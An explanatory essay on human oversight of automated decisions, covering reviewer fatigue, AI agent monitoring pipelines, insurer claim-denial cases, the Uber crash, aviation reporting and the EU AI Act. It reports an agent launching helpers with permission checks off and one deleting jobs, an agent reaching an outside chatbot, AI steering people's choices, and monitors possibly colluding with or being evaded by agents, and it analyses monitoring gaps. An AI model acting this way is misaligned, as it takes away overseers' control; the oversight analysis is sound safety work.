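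The model's main assumption is how quickly the reviewer tires. She catches every dangerous action among her first C requests, and her detection rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of requests she has handled, her detection rate is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

With C at 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Her catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and is one in five from the 65th onwards.

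Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when she saw everything. With C at 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when she saw everything.

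Nobody has tested the model on people. Turan simulated the reviewer and acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that the reviewer tires. Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous, and three AI systems playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately about them. The one told to be pragmatic called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, a far higher share than an overseer looking for rare errors would see.

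Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that detection falls as requests accumulate, but its testers' detection rate started at about 17%, not 100%. The airport studies suggest that the decline also depends on pace, since screeners who had more time for each image kept up their detection rate. In Turan's model, only the number of requests matters, and the reviewer never recovers with rest.

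The result also depends on the order in which requests arrive. Suppose a monitor ranks the insurer's 400 daily drafts by how suspicious they look, and the claims reviewer tires as in Turan's model, with C at 25. The shares in the second column below are invented. The last two columns give the share of the day's errors she would catch, first if she read the drafts in random order and then if she started with the most suspicious.

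| Drafts sent to her | Share of all errors in those drafts | Caught, random order | Caught, most suspicious first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40 | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| 65 | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| 400 | 100% | 29% | 78% |

If she reads the drafts in random order, sending her more than about 40 makes things worse, because routine drafts use up her attention before she reaches some of the errors. If she reads the most suspicious ones first, the extra drafts come last and only take up time. An insurer can sort a day's drafts this way because the drafts can wait a few hours. Someone approving an agent's actions has to answer each request as it comes or leave the agent idle, so the threshold matters much more.

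### From automatic flag to human review

AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use for research and programming. The monitors usually read a record of the agent's work, called a transcript or trajectory, and flag anything that looks harmful. Other AI systems then filter and summarise the flags, and people read a small selection.

Pistillo and colleagues collected the figures that companies have published about this process. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in every 2,000, which is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that its system escalated between one and ten in every 100,000 internal coding trajectories for review.

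The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of real problems, so such small shares are less alarming than they sound. With 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless ones would raise 50,000 to 100,000 flags even if no agent had done anything wrong. Reading 100,000 flags at five minutes each would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. They would spend nearly all their time finding nothing, and people do that kind of work badly.

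Filtering can therefore help the human reviewers. If the insurer's monitor flagged eight drafts a day and three of them contained errors, the reviewer would find an error in more than a third of the files she read, instead of one in a hundred. That should greatly weaken the prevalence effect. But reviewers then depend on the filter. If Anthropic's filter discards a real problem along with the thousands of false alarms, that problem will not be among the 50 transcripts that people read.

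The chain from monitor to person also takes time, and the human part can account for most of it. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an AI agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, so nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began.

These times do not show whether the reviewer was unsure what had happened, needed permission or had trouble stopping the run. Each cause would need a different remedy. If reviewers hesitate because they expect blame for interrupting expensive work, the company could let them pause a run before investigating, with no penalty for a false alarm.

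Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a new model is first in use. A review that late can uncover a pattern of bad behaviour and help the company prevent it from happening again, but it can rarely stop the original action.

A sudden rise in flags would make the delays longer. Pistillo and colleagues point out that 5,000 flags from a single incident would take about two years to review at 50 a week. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, and many of the flags might concern the same behaviour. Even so, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way that systems of many agents can fail.

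### Activity that no monitor reads

Bainbridge warned that somebody has to notice when an automatic alarm stops working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that nobody noticed for almost a year. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block dangerous biological requests did not run on traffic from roughly 50,000 outside workers giving feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer.

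Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own report. These classifiers screened people's requests rather than agents' work, but an agent monitor could fail the same way. To the people waiting for flags, a monitor that is switched off looks the same as one that has found nothing. Planting one test request each week would have exposed the fault within days.

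A working monitor can also miss much of the traffic. In the arrangements rud.is describes, one monitor covered all the extended reasoning from the agent set-ups Anthropic's staff used most often, while another read only 0.2% of some other traffic in which AI systems used tools. Sampling at that rate works reasonably well for estimating how often something common happens, but poorly for catching something rare. If a harmful episode consisted of 100 exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

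In another incident from the same report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and neither the agent nor any of the helper agents it started was monitored. One of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The first agent had started its helpers with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented that. Anthropic also states in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

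### Blind spots in common

A monitor that reads everything can still miss what the agent missed, especially if the two systems are closely related. Anthropic's classifier and internal monitors are versions of Claude, and so are the agents they watch. Pistillo and colleagues describe shared blind spots as a widely acknowledged risk, and add that monitors could collude with agents or that agents could evade monitoring altogether. A second monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as in the extension of Diamond's banking model.

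Some developers run into this problem without realising it. One of Dhanorkar's participants gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence is sensible if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but if they learned from much the same material, they may agree on a wrong answer.

Anthropic's experiment provides a rough test of whether people, who think differently from an AI system, catch what it misses. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those (about 5%). If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, perhaps because they looked less dangerous. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

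The testers had little reason to be attentive, and more attentive people would have added more. But the result is still a reason not to assume that a person and a machine are two independent checks.

Companies can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor different information. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it. Outside testers can look for errors that the company hasn't thought of. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried the classifier on simulated harmful actions and shared with Anthropic some of those the classifier missed. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier caught about half of its earlier misses on a set that Anthropic had not seen, and missed about 2% of the actions it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to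 7%.

Finding a monitor's misses in ordinary work is much slower. Suppose the insurer's monitor catches three of the day's four errors. The reviewer could judge every flagged draft correctly and never learn about the fourth. If she also read ten unflagged drafts a day, chosen at random, she would find a missed error about once every eight weeks.

### Sharing responsibility for checking

When several AI agents share the job of checking, each might leave a problem for another to report, and none of them may report it. People in groups do much the same when they feel less personally responsible, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

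In the volunteer's dilemma, ten reviewers leave more files unread than one would, because reading is a burden each would rather avoid. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of that burden, so the dilemma is only a weak guide to how teams of agents behave.

A company could guard against the problem cheaply by making one agent responsible for checking and for reporting problems to a person. The company would still have to monitor that agent, since every other agent might then rely on it.

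The same question arises among the people behind the monitors. If a flag goes to a shared inbox that six engineers can read, each may assume that another has dealt with it. The volunteer's dilemma applies more directly to them, since reading a flag takes time they could spend on other work. This is a good reason to assign each flag to one person.

### What happens to the reviewers' skills

Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose skills they rarely used, and Dhanorkar's participants described something similar. One developer said their understanding of code an agent had written was "very surface level". They had spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size, because they first had to work out how the agent's code was organised.

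This is a loss of familiarity with a particular program, which is not quite the same as a loss of skill. A developer who knows less about what the agent built may still program as well as ever. The interviews cannot separate the two losses, and measuring lost skill would require testing the same people over several years.

Either would be a problem for oversight. Another participant released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved far fewer hidden defects than advanced programmers, so the participant's careful reading may not have protected much against defects. An employer could preserve some knowledge by having developers write part of each program themselves, though this would slow the work somewhat.

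Reviewers may also come to depend on the AI system's account of a case. At Anthropic, people see flagged transcripts after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial of research decisions in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. The agent's influence on those choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, the result is a good reason to let reviewers open the full transcript and give them enough time to read it.

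### How well the human reviewers do

No AI company has published how often its own safety reviewers recognise a real problem. Anthropic reported that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies had begun to stress-test their AI monitors but found no comparable public test of the people behind them.

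Anthropic's figure of 13.6% is a poor guide to how well these reviewers perform, because it comes from testers who were approving routine requests while trying to finish something else. The company's reviewers specialize in controlling AI systems, read about 50 cases a week between them, and know that every case has already been flagged as suspicious. They may catch nearly everything they see, or they may have learned that most flags are false alarms and begun to dismiss them too quickly.

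The missing figure matters because a problem has to get through every stage before anyone acts on it. In an invented example, monitors read 90% of agent activity and flag 89% of the problems in it, the filter keeps 90% of those, and people recognise 80% of the problems that reach them. Multiplying the four gives an overall detection rate of about 58%. A monitor that flagged 99% of the problems it read would raise this only to 64%. With the original monitor, if people recognised 40% of problems instead of 80%, the overall rate would fall to 29%, and the drop would not appear in the monitor's own test results.

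## Cases where careful checking was punished, and where the penalty was lifted

The claims reviewer is hypothetical, but two large American health insurers have employed people in similar jobs, and both are now being sued over it. In a third case, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had rarely checked whether the woman overseeing the car was watching. Aviation regulators have instead promised staff that they can report their own mistakes without punishment.

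### Signing denials in batches at Cigna

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness, and sent claims that didn't match to the doctors. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

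According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the five minutes per file that the invented reviewer needs, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for those two months.

Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for a denial, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than examining it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A proper review costing even $200 would have exceeded that saving, so the change would save money only if nobody read the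 files.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica did not report that slow doctors lost pay or their jobs, so the scorecard shows that Cigna measured speed but does not prove that it penalized slowness. Still, a doctor who wanted to read every file would have been working against the system's design. This is close to the "bad job" that Fahn and colleagues describe, in which a firm keeps a person in the process but stops expecting care from them.

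The letters carried the doctors' signatures, so patients who suspected carelessness blamed the doctors. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter refusing to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He suspected that the doctor who signed it had given his case little attention. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would seldom learn of their mistakes.

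Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the system determined only who paid. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built it, said it caught claims Cigna had a right to deny and that patients could still appeal. In its formal answer to a California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

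That lawsuit has narrowed. In March 2025 the judge let part of it proceed but found that none of the six plaintiffs had properly stated a claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of them lacked standing to challenge PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. On October 30 they asked the court to let them represent 3 million Cigna members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and neither court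 has decided whether Cigna broke the law.

### Keeping to the predicted date at naviHealth

Cigna's doctors had no time to disagree with the software. Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, spoke with patients and had the training to question the predictions of naviHealth's software, but former employees say they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with it.

naviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. Its nH Predict algorithm compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Case managers, many of them trained therapists, gather the medical records and can recommend a longer stay. A company doctor makes the final decision.

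Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the medical news site STAT, obtained documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing it, even when the patient was entitled to the extra days.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, but this gave her little flexibility. Suppose she has 27 patients, as one case manager did, and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each. The total is 459 days, so a 1% allowance gives her about four and a half days to share among all 27. In a case that a nursing-home association described to the US Senate, the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those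 extra days for one patient are more than three times the allowance for the whole group.

The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those that ended because the patient went back to hospital. A case manager's figures could therefore improve when a patient got sicker, and they got worse when a patient recovered slowly.

In the threshold model, a penalty for overriding the machine gives a reviewer a reason to keep quiet about errors she finds. The former case managers described much the same thing. They could see that a patient wasn't ready to leave, but most of their requests for more time failed, and some case managers stopped asking. The doctors above them did not always check the cases carefully either. When staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."

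Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target and deadlines for paperwork. Before that, patients' families had blamed her, and some had screamed at her. She told them she was only a messenger and that a company doctor made the decision.

UnitedHealth denied to STAT that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. It said that medical directors base their decisions on Medicare's rules, and that the 1% target was one of several measures, drawn from company-wide data and never applied to an individual patient. A paragraph of the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and their families brought in Minnesota, repeats STAT's account of the target and the dismissals. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026)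 denies that paragraph outright and notes that the court has dismissed most of the original claims.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the complaint's best-known figure, an error rate of 90%, is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The complaint also claims that only 0.2% of patients appeal, but its source is a study of a different kind of insurance. Across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. If a successful appeal means the refusal was wrong, at least 10% of the refusals were wrong. The true share could be as high as 98%, because nobody re-examined the refusals that patients accepted. An insurer could narrow that range by having independent doctors review a random sample of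 those refusals.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether the company had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those records could settle much of the dispute about the target. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists four later scheduling orders, which may have moved those dates.

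### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, had been looking down at her phone.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examines the crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and predicted her path afresh each time. When it recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless hard braking, and relied on the operator to step in.

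The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which it said had led the company to assess risks poorly, oversee its operators ineffectively and do too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators at work, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

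This is a weaker example of a competing incentive than the two insurers, because the board did not find that Uber punished operators for paying attention. Uber had left operators with almost no penalty for inattention, since a distracted operator no longer had a colleague beside her and supervisors were unlikely to notice. The work was also the kind of passive watching that Mackworth's radar observers could not sustain.

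The operator bore almost all of the legal consequences. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber suspended its tests after the crash, then resumed them with two operators per car and live monitoring of their attention. It later sold its self-driving business.

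### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in these jobs to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a highly automated system fails, the nearest human being may take the blame for a failure they had little control over. That protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it. Elish's historical examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

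The idea fits the naviHealth case managers best, if the former employees' account is right. The case managers dealt with the families face to face, but the company set the target and its doctors made the decisions. Cigna's doctors had more power, since each could in principle have refused to sign, but the batch would probably then have gone to somebody else.

The Uber operator fits Elish's argument less well, because she could have put the phone away, and the crash might not have happened if she had. But the argument does not require her to be innocent, because a person can be at fault and still carry blame that belongs partly to others. An investigator who looked only at her phone use would have left the next operator alone in the car, with nobody reviewing the recordings.

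### Immunity for people who report their own mistakes

Aviation regulators had reason to worry about blame because it kept information from them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

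The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before anyone else can use a report.

Pilots also get limited immunity in return for reporting. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The breach must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or lack of competence.

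Suppose a pilot has strayed from her assigned altitude, the penalty would be as bad for her as losing $10,000, and there is a 5% chance that anyone finds out. Staying silent costs her $500 on average. If reporting the error guaranteed the penalty, it would cost her $10,000, so she would say nothing. With immunity, reporting takes a few minutes and removes the $500 risk. The FAA gives up a penalty it would seldom have imposed and learns about an error it would otherwise have missed 19 times out of 20.

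Denmark's air traffic controllers had been reporting very little, partly because they feared punishment and publicity. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment for aviation staff. Staff had to report within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. Anyone who broke the confidentiality could be punished.

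*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, gives the results for Danish air traffic control. Staff filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

### Why more reports do not prove more care

The number of reports depends on how many errors people make, how many they notice and how many of those they are willing to report. Danish controllers obviously did not become 65 times more careless in a year, but the rise in reports does not show that they became more careful either. If staff make 1,000 errors a year and report 2% of them, managers receive 20 reports. If errors rise to 1,200 and staff report half, managers receive 600, although safety has become worse.

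The rules about what to report also matter. Denmark made reporting compulsory when it removed the penalty, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in the figures. Reports of near-misses roughly tripled while the total rose far more, which suggests that most of the new reports concerned events staff would previously have considered too minor to mention. NASA's intake grew from roughly 400 reports a month in the early years to more than 8,000 by the late 2010s, but over that time reporting moved online and airlines set up their own schemes that pass reports to NASA.

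Reports make systems safer only if somebody acts on them, for example by redesigning a confusing instruction. To tell whether the change worked, a regulator needs a measure that does not depend on staff reports, such as radar records of aircraft flying too close together. An insurer could use planted errors in the same way. If its reviewers filed more reports and missed a smaller share of the planted errors, the insurer would have much better evidence of greater care than either figure alone would provide.

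### Where just culture draws the line

The limits on immunity in both countries reflect an idea called just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) as an atmosphere of trust in which people feel safe giving information about errors, but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. People are not punished for honest slips, but they are still punished for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

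Many cases lie between the two. The safety consultant David Marx calls it "at-risk behaviour" when people drift into a shortcut because it saves time and nothing has yet gone wrong. Marx recommends coaching them and removing whatever rewards the shortcut. Approval fatigue seems to belong in this category. A developer who approves the sixtieth request unread has probably stopped thinking of it as a risk, which is not quite the same as making a slip.

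Reason also recommends a substitution test, which asks whether a similarly qualified person in the same circumstances might well have done the same thing. The invented claims reviewer would pass easily because, with 72 seconds per file, all of her colleagues skim too. The test rightly directs attention to the quota, but if a whole department has become careless, each member can point to the others. The employer therefore also has to ask why the practice became normal and whether anyone tried to stop it.

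The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that the more important question is who decides which errors were honest. A claims manager with that power can forgive errors that saved the company money and punish those that cost it money. An outsider would have less reason to do so, although outsiders also find it easy to call a decision reckless once they know how it turned out.

### Tennis umpires under review

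Even without formal penalties, people are still embarrassed to be wrong in front of others. Professional tennis is a good place to measure the effect of this embarrassment. In 2006 tournaments began letting players challenge line calls and showing the whole stadium a replay from the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. Everyone there could now see umpires' mistakes that had previously been open to argument.

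David Almog, Romain Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, used ball-tracking data to compare umpires' calls before and after this change. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once players could challenge them, which suggests that they paid closer attention because they could be corrected. But they also began calling more balls in, so they wrongly called fewer good balls out but missed more balls that were out.

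The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more embarrassing than a wrong "in" call. The "out" call stops the rally, and a successful challenge shows the crowd that the umpire interrupted play for nothing. After a wrong "in" call, the players may carry on. Almog and colleagues estimated from the umpires' choices that the umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls after the reviews began.

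The study compares periods without randomly assigning reviews, so other changes in the sport could have contributed. Umpires also judge a ball in an instant and see many close calls, unlike someone watching for one error in a hundred. Still, a general improvement in attention alone would not explain a shift from one kind of error to the other.

Employers can unintentionally cause the same kind of shift. If an insurer reviews only the refusals that patients appeal, its reviewers have a reason to approve doubtful claims. If it reviews only stays that exceed a prediction, as reportedly happened under naviHealth's target, the reviewers have a reason to cut care short. A total error count would hide either change, so the insurer needs to sample both approvals and refusals and report the two error rates separately.

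### Removing a penalty without removing accountability

A family whose relative went home too early might reasonably object that if nobody is punished for mistakes, people may stop trying to avoid them, and those harmed get no justice.

The penalties in the insurers' cases did not hold anyone accountable for working carefully. A length-of-stay target holds a case manager accountable for how long patients stay. If naviHealth dropped the target, it could still discipline a case manager who invented a medical note or ignored a patient's file. It would also have better grounds, because she could no longer say that she would have lost her job for reading the file properly. The Gujarat experiment both made auditors independent of the plants they inspected and checked their readings more closely than before.

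Immunity for honest errors is harder to defend, because a pilot who knows that a report will protect her has slightly less to fear from straying off course. This loss of deterrence is probably small for unintended slips, and pilots have their own lives at stake. A claims reviewer takes no such risk and may face no consequences for a mistake that harms a patient, so the limits on immunity matter more for her. One such limit, the five-year rule for pilots, prevents them from repeatedly using reports to excuse the same carelessness.

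The people who set the conditions also have to be held accountable. In Tempe, punishing the operator could deter other operators from using their phones, but Uber had to restore the second crew member and make supervisors watch the recordings. Similarly, immunity for a claims reviewer should not extend to a manager who sets a quota knowing that nobody can meet it and still read the files.

The invented insurer could waive any penalty if its reviewer reported, within a few days, a draft she had approved without reading it properly. A colleague would then reopen the file, ideally before the patient received a decision. She would still face discipline for hiding an error or, once the quota was gone, for approving files she had not opened. If she reported 50 drafts in a week, her manager would have to explain the workload.

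## What laws and official proposals require

An insurer could drop its speed rating, hire a monitor and plant errors in its reviewers' files without a law requiring it, but if the reports about Cigna and naviHealth are right, some employers won't. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law so far that requires people to oversee AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries with similar but less specific rules.

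### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the insurer that employs the claims reviewer bought its AI system from a software company, and the system counted as high-risk, the insurer would be the deployer.

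According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

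Neither set of duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them. *Artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14's most concrete oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks matter because pairs who searched luggage images together in Wolfe's experiment did no better at finding rare targets. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work.

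The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company can't avoid the classification by having an employee approve each decision. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidelines cover only classification, not how to oversee a system, and that guidance on the duties for high-risk systems will follow.

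### Speed quotas

Neither article mentions speed quotas, caseloads or penalties for overriding a machine. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures, and an insurer could cite this provision to defend a quota.

A lawyer on the other side could argue that a reviewer who gets 72 seconds for a file that takes five minutes lacks the "necessary support", and that a case manager who could lose her job for disagreeing with an algorithm lacks the "authority" to override it. The EDPS, the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, recognises the second problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warning that people may be afraid to override a system, particularly if its recommendation might later prove correct. But the document doesn't interpret the law, and courts have had no chance to rule on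 duties that haven't started.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be held responsible. The Act mentions the bias only in the article addressed to providers, who control the screen and the instructions. Research has linked the bias to screen design, but also to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, most of which the deployer controls.

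Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. But awareness is a weak goal, because a reviewer could know all about the bias and still have only 72 seconds per file. A smaller caseload would make the bias less likely even if reviewers were no more aware of it.

The Act could limit review speed only indirectly. A provider can specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions limited each reviewer to 96 files a day, the insurer would need about four times as many reviewers as it does at 400 a day. Few providers would write such a limit, since customers could buy from a competitor who didn't. An insurer that built its own system would be both provider and deployer, so there would be no outside party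 to set the limit.

### Tests of the overseers

The two articles do not explicitly require anyone to test overseers either. The EU's rules for airport screeners are much more specific. They limit the length of screening sessions and require extra training for screeners who miss too many projected threats.

European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight that could add some detail, and companies could follow it to help show that they comply with Article 14. The draft published in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses headed "Testing for automation bias" and "Overload and conflict". DIN, the German standards institute, set an October 7 deadline for comments, so the final version may differ.

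Who takes the test, and when, will matter more than the heading it falls under. A provider that tests volunteers before selling the system could discover that its display misleads people, but not that reviewers at one insurer had stopped reading by mid-afternoon. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, lists a measure called "Awareness. Forced error", which sounds closer to a planted test.

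Langer and co-authors compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that an overseer had heard about automation bias, received training and been given a stop button. The claims reviewer's employer could meet all three requirements without changing her quota. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed its errors and overrode them.

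Empirical testing needs people who know how to run such studies, the results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often to repeat it as systems and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and adding an empirical test when the checklist leaves doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing every oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it.

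Planting errors requires more resources in a one-off study than for an employer with a steady flow of work. Four planted files a day would take the claims reviewer less than five minutes at her current pace, or 20 minutes if she read them properly. The employer would also have to create realistic errors and make sure that none of them reached a patient.

Any test of overseers should also count false alarms, where they reject correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names only the bias towards accepting the machine's output, so providers may design systems that encourage people to reject too much. A reviewer's independence from the machine does not help a patient if it leads the reviewer to refuse a sound claim.

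### Proving that nobody was looking

Even a clear duty to make overseers aware of automation bias would be difficult to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider may think a warning in the manual is enough, but Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think that if automation bias occurs, this could itself be evidence that a company had failed in its duty.

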